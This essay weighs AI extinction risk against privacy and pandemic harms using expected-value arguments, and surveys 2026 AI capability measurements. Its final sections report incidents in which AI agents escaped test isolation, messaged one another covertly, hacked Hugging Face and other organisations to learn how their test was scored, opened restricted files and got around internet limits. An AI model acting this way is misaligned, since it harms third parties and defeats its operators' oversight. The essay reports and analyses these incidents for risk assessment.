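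Parfit gave more weight to the last 1% of deaths because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing those survivors would prevent almost all of human history. He would be wrong if only deaths mattered, since with today's population the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only 82 million more. His argument also assumes that the survivors would recover. If the first war had an even chance of ending civilisation for good, much of the expected loss would come from that war.

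Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lived a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. His largest estimate, which includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, is 10⁵⁴ years of life.

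Bostrom concluded that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered this as a rule of thumb and accepted that people have other moral aims. The rule differs from choosing the option with the best worst case. Extinction is always the worst case because nobody can reduce its probability to zero, and Bostrom pointed out that planning for it would mean enjoying the present as if there were no future.

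Many people deny that it is a loss if future people never exist. A couple who decide not to have children don't seem to wrong the children they might have had. But there are other reasons to think extinction is especially bad. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, mentions philosophers who point out that extinction would leave projects unfinished and end every culture and family. These reasons support treating extinction as much worse than a disaster with survivors, but they don't provide a number like 10¹⁶ to multiply by.

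### People affected, deaths and future lives

The ranking of the hazards can change even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The table below uses invented figures for twenty-five years. Privacy harms affect 3 billion people and lead to 100,000 deaths. The pandemic is the one in the break-even example and would infect 2 billion people. AI has a 0.05% chance of causing extinction, less than half the break-even point.

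| Hazard | Expected people affected | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected lives lost, including 100 billion future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy harms | 3 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pandemic | 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million |
| Extinction from AI | 4.1 million | 4.1 million | 54 million |

Privacy harms rank first by number of people affected, the pandemic ranks first by deaths, and AI ranks first once the count includes future lives. Assuming 100 billion future lives is quite modest, since demographers think more people than that have already been born. With Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, the bottom right figure would be 5 trillion.

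A stolen card number counts as much as a death if the measure is the number of people affected. Counting only deaths leaves out nearly everything that is bad about losing privacy. For a claim about the next few decades, the fairest measure is probably harm to people now alive, with some weight for injuries that don't kill. This measure doesn't require agreement about the value of people who may never exist.

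### Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics

The philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses of existential risk over the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. The AI estimate combines a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his main estimates had moved far.

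If the risks were spread evenly over the century, which Ord doesn't claim, his figures would imply about a 2.6% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over twenty-five years and a 0.8% chance of one from an engineered pandemic. Both are well above the break-even point of 0.12%, though an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Anyone who ranks AI above ordinary pandemics because of Ord's figures should rank engineered pandemics higher too. A health ministry that accepted his figures would have good reason to spend more on laboratory safety and DNA screening.

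Ord's ranking of AI above engineered pandemics is much less secure. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and if the AI figure alone were three times too high, the two risks would be equal. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA thought this margin might be too narrow. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" covered people misusing AI, or systems that obey their owners at everyone else's expense. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord didn't support either of his pandemic figures well enough. Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgements, and they carry much less authority than an estimate based on past events.

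### Uncertain doesn't mean unlikely

Bostrom compares an unknown risk to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. A traveller who can't tell whether it does has no reason to treat the cave as safe, and he should stay out if he would gain little by going in.

An estimate of a tiny probability can also be wrong, and the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the estimate itself. If there is a 5% chance that Nilsson's reasoning contains a serious flaw, and the chance of extinction is 5% if it does, rather than his 0.01%, then the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.26%. (Both 5% figures are invented.) That is 26 times Nilsson's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

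Doubt about one's own reasoning tends to raise very low estimates more than it lowers high ones. For example, someone who starts at 10% and then accepts an even chance that the whole argument is worthless still ends up at 5%.

Bengio considers the objection that risks should count for less when they are far off or hard to model. He agrees that uncertainty matters and gives it as one reason why he cares about AI's present harms. But when a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, he thinks the right response is to work on the details. To help with this, he asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

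- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if B or C happens.

The risk is then roughly A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D). With invented answers of 50%, 10%, 20% and 80%, it is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2 = 2.8%. Bengio would calculate this product for each of many people and average the results. Averaging the answers to each question before multiplying can give a different result, because someone who expects capable machines soon may also expect weak defences. Suppose a risk needs three steps, and half of the experts give each step a 10% chance while the other half give each step 50%. The average of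 their final results is 6.3%, but averaging first gives 30% for each step and a product of 2.7%.

Averages have a serious weakness, which is that one extreme answer can largely determine them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If 99 people answered one in a billion and one person answered 10%, the average would be 0.1%, almost all of it from that one answer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts. It accepts that concrete evidence may come too late, but notes that governments must set priorities, and gives alien invasion as an example of a risk they don't worry much about.

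This criticism is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a government that spends nothing on AI risk is also making a judgement about its size. To use the break-even point, the government doesn't have to choose between 1% and 5%. It only has to decide whether it is confident that the chance is below 0.12%. Such confidence is hard to justify when experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten billion, although this disagreement is not evidence that the risk is high either.

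### How the worst cases can dominate an average

Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 10% chance of happening, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster a hundred times less likely. The expected deaths from disasters that kill 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion people are then 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100. A planner could ignore the largest disasters without much error.

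If each tenfold increase in deaths only halves the chance, the four figures become 100,000, 500,000, 2.5 million and 12.5 million. The largest disaster has only a 1.25% chance of happening but accounts for 80% of the expected deaths. Statisticians call a range of outcomes like this heavy-tailed. A planner who prepared only for the smaller disasters would seem to have been right most of the time.

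Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, applied this idea to climate change in 2009. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. They have limited data, so they must estimate both the most likely value and how far the truth might be from it. Uncertainty about that spread makes extreme values more likely than an ordinary bell curve would suggest. If the damage from extreme warming rises faster than its probability falls, the worst cases account for most of the expected loss. In Weitzman's model, the amount society should pay to avoid them grew without limit unless the worst possible loss was capped.

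William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this extreme result depends on special assumptions about how quickly the probabilities fall and how bad the losses can get. Deaths among people now alive are capped at 8.2 billion. Even with that cap, the worst cases can still make up most of the total.

Ord's account of climate research shows how better evidence can lower the estimated chance of an extreme outcome. When he wrote *The Precipice*, scientists gave about a two-thirds chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a one-in-six chance of greater warming. They have since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and are 95% confident that the warming would be below 5°C. The mildest outcomes also became less likely, but Ord now thinks the existential risk is lower because so much of it had come from the hottest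 cases.

Pandemics show some evidence of a heavy tail, since Marani and colleagues found that the chance of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises. Nobody has similar data for AI. A heavy tail is a reasonable conjecture there, because software can spread quickly and many systems may share one flaw. Research that showed how far an AI failure could spread would be valuable even if it prevented nothing directly.

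### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a philosopher for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with many times its value. Suppose the philosopher thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is honest. If the stranger promises a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, the expected return is a thousand wallets, so the philosopher should apparently hand it over. If he still refuses, the stranger can promise more.

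In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a certain good. Bostrom's largest figures lead toward this view. Even giving the estimate of 10⁵⁴ years only a 1% chance of being right, he calculates that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. With figures this large, it hardly matters whether Nilsson or Ord is right about AI. People should be suspicious of an argument that works equally well for almost any probability.

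The break-even example is quite different from the stranger's promise. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which gives an average American roughly a 0.3% chance of dying that way within twenty-five years. That is more than twice the break-even chance of extinction, and hardly anyone thinks it is fanatical to wear a seat belt. There are also physical reasons to take AI or an engineered virus seriously, and researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to disaster. The stranger offers no evidence except his word, which becomes less believable as he promises more.

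Small reductions in risk can add up, even if a critic is right that any one project has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. A $1 million grant that lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a billion would still save about eight lives in expectation, and a thousand such grants might lower the risk by one in a million. Many ordinary public decisions, including voting and vaccination, also depend on small contributions.

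Ignoring every probability below some limit would stop Pascal's mugger, but small risks can add up. If a government ignored a thousand separate dangers because each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, it would be ignoring a total risk of about 1%. It could also justify ignoring any danger by dividing it into parts that each fall below the limit. A better rule is to demand more evidence as the claimed stakes and the proposed sacrifice grow.

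Reducing the risk of extinction could mean sacrificing privacy. Bengio considers the worry that fear of extinction could lead to authoritarian governments that watch everyone through cameras and monitor every keyboard. He replies that reducing the risk from AI requires protecting democracy, because authoritarian leaders care most about their own power and lack the checks that might stop a disastrous decision. This is a persuasive argument against total surveillance, but it is less helpful for judging smaller measures, such as scanning private chats.

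### How much the far future is worth

Thorstad (2023) is the most thorough critic of Bostrom's calculations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but still thinks that writers like Bostrom overstate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing existential risk.

He objects first that extinction is a danger in every century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, it would have to get through ten million centuries, so the average risk per century would have to be under two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Achieving the seemingly tiny reduction in Bostrom's example would therefore mean making each century about a hundred thousand times safer, and people alive today have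 little control over most of those centuries.

Thorstad's second objection is that preventing one disaster leaves the others. If the total risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries even if it escapes an engineered virus. He applies this to an earlier model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion reduces biological risk by 1% of its original level. In one version of the model, saving a year of life cost between $18 and $50. With a background risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. It rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the spending is also assumed to reduce risk only in this century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

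These revised costs assume a chance of biological extinction between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would lower the cost to about $150, close to that of the best charities. So even after Thorstad's corrections, the cost depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. His third objection is that Bostrom and others neglect how populations change. In standard demographic models, there is a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion, in which case extinction would destroy fewer future lives.

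*High risk, low reward* puts the main point in a simple formula. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later risks, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r in total, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The gain doesn't depend on r, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century.

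The usual reply is that the present is especially dangerous and that the risk will fall sharply if people survive it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, getting through this century is worth 10,000v, so cutting its risk from 20% to 18% is worth 200v. If the risk stayed at 20% in later centuries, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about his argument, found it absurd to assume that the risk stays steady, since even 0.01% a century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years. That may be true, however, and an unwelcome result is not evidence that the risk will fall.

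Thorstad's criticism seriously weakens the astronomical figures but not the concern about the next few decades. A century of life for 10 billion people is a trillion years. By his own formula, cutting this century's extinction risk by a thousandth of its present level would be worth a billion years of life, as much as preventing 25 million deaths that would each take away forty years.

### Permanent harms short of extinction

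Ranking disasters by whether humanity recovers can make terrible events look minor. In Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks*, a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade counts as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. He stresses that this doesn't make such events acceptable, and he describes genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal for the people who suffer them.

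Privacy harms can be permanent even when most of humanity is unaffected. If a government uses surveillance to destroy a minority's language and religion, nobody can bring them back. A calculation of expected deaths could miss this loss entirely, but expected harm doesn't have to be measured in deaths. People can give weight to lost freedom or the end of a culture, provided they say how much and accept that others may choose differently.

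If a surveillance state were permanent, counting future generations would raise the ranking of privacy harms as well as that of AI risks. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a guide written by people who focus on existential risk, accepts that AI surveillance might help create a stable global totalitarian state, but treats misaligned AI as the more important danger.

### The case for people now alive

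Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the argument from the far future would justify measures voters would never accept, such as paying scientists to abandon slightly risky research, or cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. So they use the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

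They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of that amount, or about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 lives in expectation.

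US agencies put a price on such savings by asking what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per expected life saved, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, leaving $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, which is still more than the cost. Their own best guess is that the risk would fall by 0.5 points, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

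The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. At Shulman and Thornley's lowest valuation, the measures are worth less than they cost if the true cut is below about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley also start from Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, plus a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war over the century, which together imply a total risk of about 1.85% per decade. Someone who thinks the total is 0.05% can't believe any programme would reduce it by 0.1 points.

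The costs that Shulman and Thornley list add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Their case is mostly for preventing pandemics, and they say the biological measures would be worth their cost even if they only made another COVID-19 less likely. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year.

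Using the same cautious valuation, AI spending of $10 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but a sceptic like Littman, who doubted that researchers could tell whether they were making progress, could still question whether the spending would achieve it.

### A large risk and a good use of money

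The test for AI spending is what the next $10 billion would do. That depends on the size of the risk, but also on its neglectedness (how little other people already do about it) and its tractability (how much of it extra work would solve). In the invented town, the old dam was the greater danger but the less tractable one. As MichaelA notes, Ord's estimates deal mainly with size, so donors can't decide where to give from those estimates alone.

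According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord estimated that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. This suggests that cheap opportunities to reduce these risks remain, though low spending doesn't prove that more would help. How neglected a risk is can also change quickly. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it. Experts left the field while, in his view, the danger was rising. Both changes probably made the next donation more valuable.

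There is a strong case that pandemic prevention is tractable. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients or wastewater. Both can work against pathogens nobody has seen before, whether natural or engineered. They would also reduce everyday illness, and unlike much research on dangerous viruses, they don't help an attacker.

Someone who considers AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics could still have good reason to give $10 billion to biosecurity instead of AI safety. Spread evenly over time, Ord's estimates imply that AI has a 2.6% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over twenty-five years and engineered pandemics have a 0.8% chance. Suppose that $10 billion could remove either 1% of the AI risk or 5% of the pandemic risk, both invented figures. Spending it on AI would lower the chance of catastrophe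 by 0.026 percentage points, while spending it on pandemics would lower it by 0.04.

A legislature whose members believe AI is the larger risk might still do more good this month by passing a well-drafted privacy bill than by holding another hearing on extinction.

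## How soon dangerous systems could exist, and whether they stay under control

Davis ranked AI low largely because he believed machines with human abilities were decades away and ordinary engineering would keep them under control. Littman also thought such machines were decades away. By late 2026 there was much more evidence on both questions than either man had when he gave his view.

Littman gave even odds of human-level AI by 2062, and Davis told AI Impacts he would be surprised to see it before 2069. Neither forecast has failed yet, but either could start to look doubtful long before its date. Littman also expected the last five years before human-level AI to be rather dull, with seemingly minor milestones. If he was right about that, the lack of one great breakthrough would not mean that human-level AI was far off.

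### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same ones. A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The researchers fit a curve to its results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

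In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

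Even people who expected fast progress have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her best guess was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week.

If the length of the tasks models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, then in about twenty months, around mid-2028, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a year. If each doubling took a year instead, they would reach that point in 2032. Both dates are well before 2050, although a system that can do a year's programming is not necessarily human-level in Littman's or Davis's sense.

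The measurements are also very imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limits of its abilities.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success but only 4 hours at 80%. No hospital would accept software that failed half the time, but a criminal might, because he can try again. With a 50% chance on each of five independent attempts, he has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

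METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer could score all the original tasks, that none involved working with or against other AI agents, and that few penalized mistakes. He also objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative.

METR tried to address part of this criticism in its update. In one new task, models designed tests for METR's researchers to use, but the researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

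### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can learn something new by putting it into simple games without explaining the rules or the aim. People given no instructions solved all 135 games. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The formula squares that ratio, so a model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%.

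When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that finished every level would score 62.7% if it took about 26% more actions than the person it was compared with.

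But scores depend heavily on the set-up. Astra scored 99.9% with a second set-up adapted to OpenAI's systems, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarise what had already happened. Some of the low early scores may therefore have come from poor memory.

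Companies may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. It improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Such training could explain part of the rise, but it's hard to believe it explains a jump from under 1% to 62.7% in six months.

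Tier 4 is the hardest set in FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It contains research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 therefore can't measure further progress. The 5% and 97.6% scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

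In November, Zvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be a much greater achievement than solving any problem in FrontierMath.

AI progress in mathematics and programming may be a poor guide to progress in other work. A computer can check the answers in these two fields, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear speed-up since 2024 but includes the caveat that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

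Much of the progress has come from training large neural networks by trial and error. Littman doubted that this would be enough to reach human level, and he may still be right about judgement and common sense. But these methods have already produced systems that can work alone for much longer than someone who shared his doubts would have expected.

### Slower progress on real work

The most direct evidence about real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation from the October figures suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, while METR's figure of a work week is nearly twenty times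 as long.

OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same figures, reports that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warned that some of the change in success rates could be due to researchers giving their agents different tasks.

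In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A gap of that size wouldn't last long if real abilities grew as fast as METR's measure. Even a hundredfold gap would close in about seven doublings, or two years. So Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

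OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest the opposite. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Agents' ability to finish a long task occasionally may be improving faster than their ability to finish a short one every time. If so, a system that occasionally does something dangerous could arrive before agents that companies can rely on as workers.

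AI has increased the amount of code written far more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

METR found something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement takes people roughly $2,500 worth of working time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, and the best two gained only about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models might do better. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that on a new set of long, realistic assignments in fields such as finance, law and security, the best model completed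 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report, so the public statement is now weak evidence for slow change.

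METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The staff attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. On those figures, without AI's help Anthropic's progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

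There are several reasons to treat this estimate with caution. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the index covers work that is easy to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but companies also spend on staff and experiments.

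Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster.

Littman thought a machine was unlikely to make itself superhuman by introspection. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this, since people there still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. But if a company's progress doubles in speed, it will reach any given level of capability sooner, even if people still direct the research. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

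### Current forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

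Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, four times Littman's estimate for human-level AI by then, and the institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The institute also thinks recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expected much earlier dates. They forecast August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a harder version that includes assembling a model car.

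Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. He now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes him and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very many people within six months. Even most people who fear AI takeover expect such extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

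The original *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. Naam notes that in its fast version, AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, while METR's latest figure is tasks that take a week. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. He also says that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

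These forecasts are about different events, so averaging their dates would mean little. It's reasonable to expect that AI won't match people at everything until after 2050. The belief that dangerous systems are decades away is much harder to defend, because a system that can work alone for days could do serious damage without such broad ability.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

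The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but it took OpenAI until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents also probed US government websites during the summer, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files.

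The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour when it ran simulations with an early version of GPT-6 Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody outside the simulation was harmed. These percentages don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, when the safeguards are on. But companies run many agents at once, and a 6.3% chance per run would mean a 48% chance of at least one attack in ten independent runs.

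The real incidents caused harm. Intruders got into companies' systems, unauthorised code ran on other people's computers, and an agent had access to files that should have been off-limits. None of this came near a million deaths, the lower threshold for a catastrophe. The effects resembled those of ordinary break-ins by human hackers.

### Loss of control or faulty tests

People who see the incidents as faulty tests can point out that the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test. Their developers had asked them to attack something, and the barriers that should have kept them away from real targets failed. Anthropic's tests were badly configured too. On this view, the incidents show a need for better barriers, not that AI has escaped human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives this calmer view some support, since METR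 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low.

The alarming view starts from what the agents at OpenAI did once the barriers failed. Unlike a leaking valve, they searched for other gaps and recruited hundreds of other agents to help. They communicated in ways that nobody had approved and attacked a real company to learn about their own test. Their operators hadn't intended this and didn't know about it for about a week.

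Loss of control also requires that the operators can't readily stop the system. The July attack meets this condition only in the sense that OpenAI couldn't stop the attack before noticing it. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. On 20 September, it stopped a training run after an agent got around limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The off switch that Davis relied on worked that time, but operators can use it only if they notice the problem.

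The two readings are compatible, since each incident combined a weak barrier with an agent that went through it. Developers can work on both problems. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had spent two months responding to the July attack, so fixing one set of barriers evidently wasn't enough. If incidents become rarer as models improve, that will support the faulty-test reading. The institute's simulations are an early sign of the opposite trend, since the newer model attacked more often than the older one.

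These are also the smaller failures that Garfinkel expected to come before any disaster. Developers can learn from them if somebody notices them and companies report them.

### Davis's three tests

When AI Impacts asked Davis what would change his mind, he named startling progress in machines' understanding of the world, AI systems that inherently turned malevolent or pursued their own purposes, and people developing such systems uncontrollably.

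He said he would be impressed by progress in understanding, such as a system that answered every question in a science set designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, or a program that could answer questions about a simple story or film.

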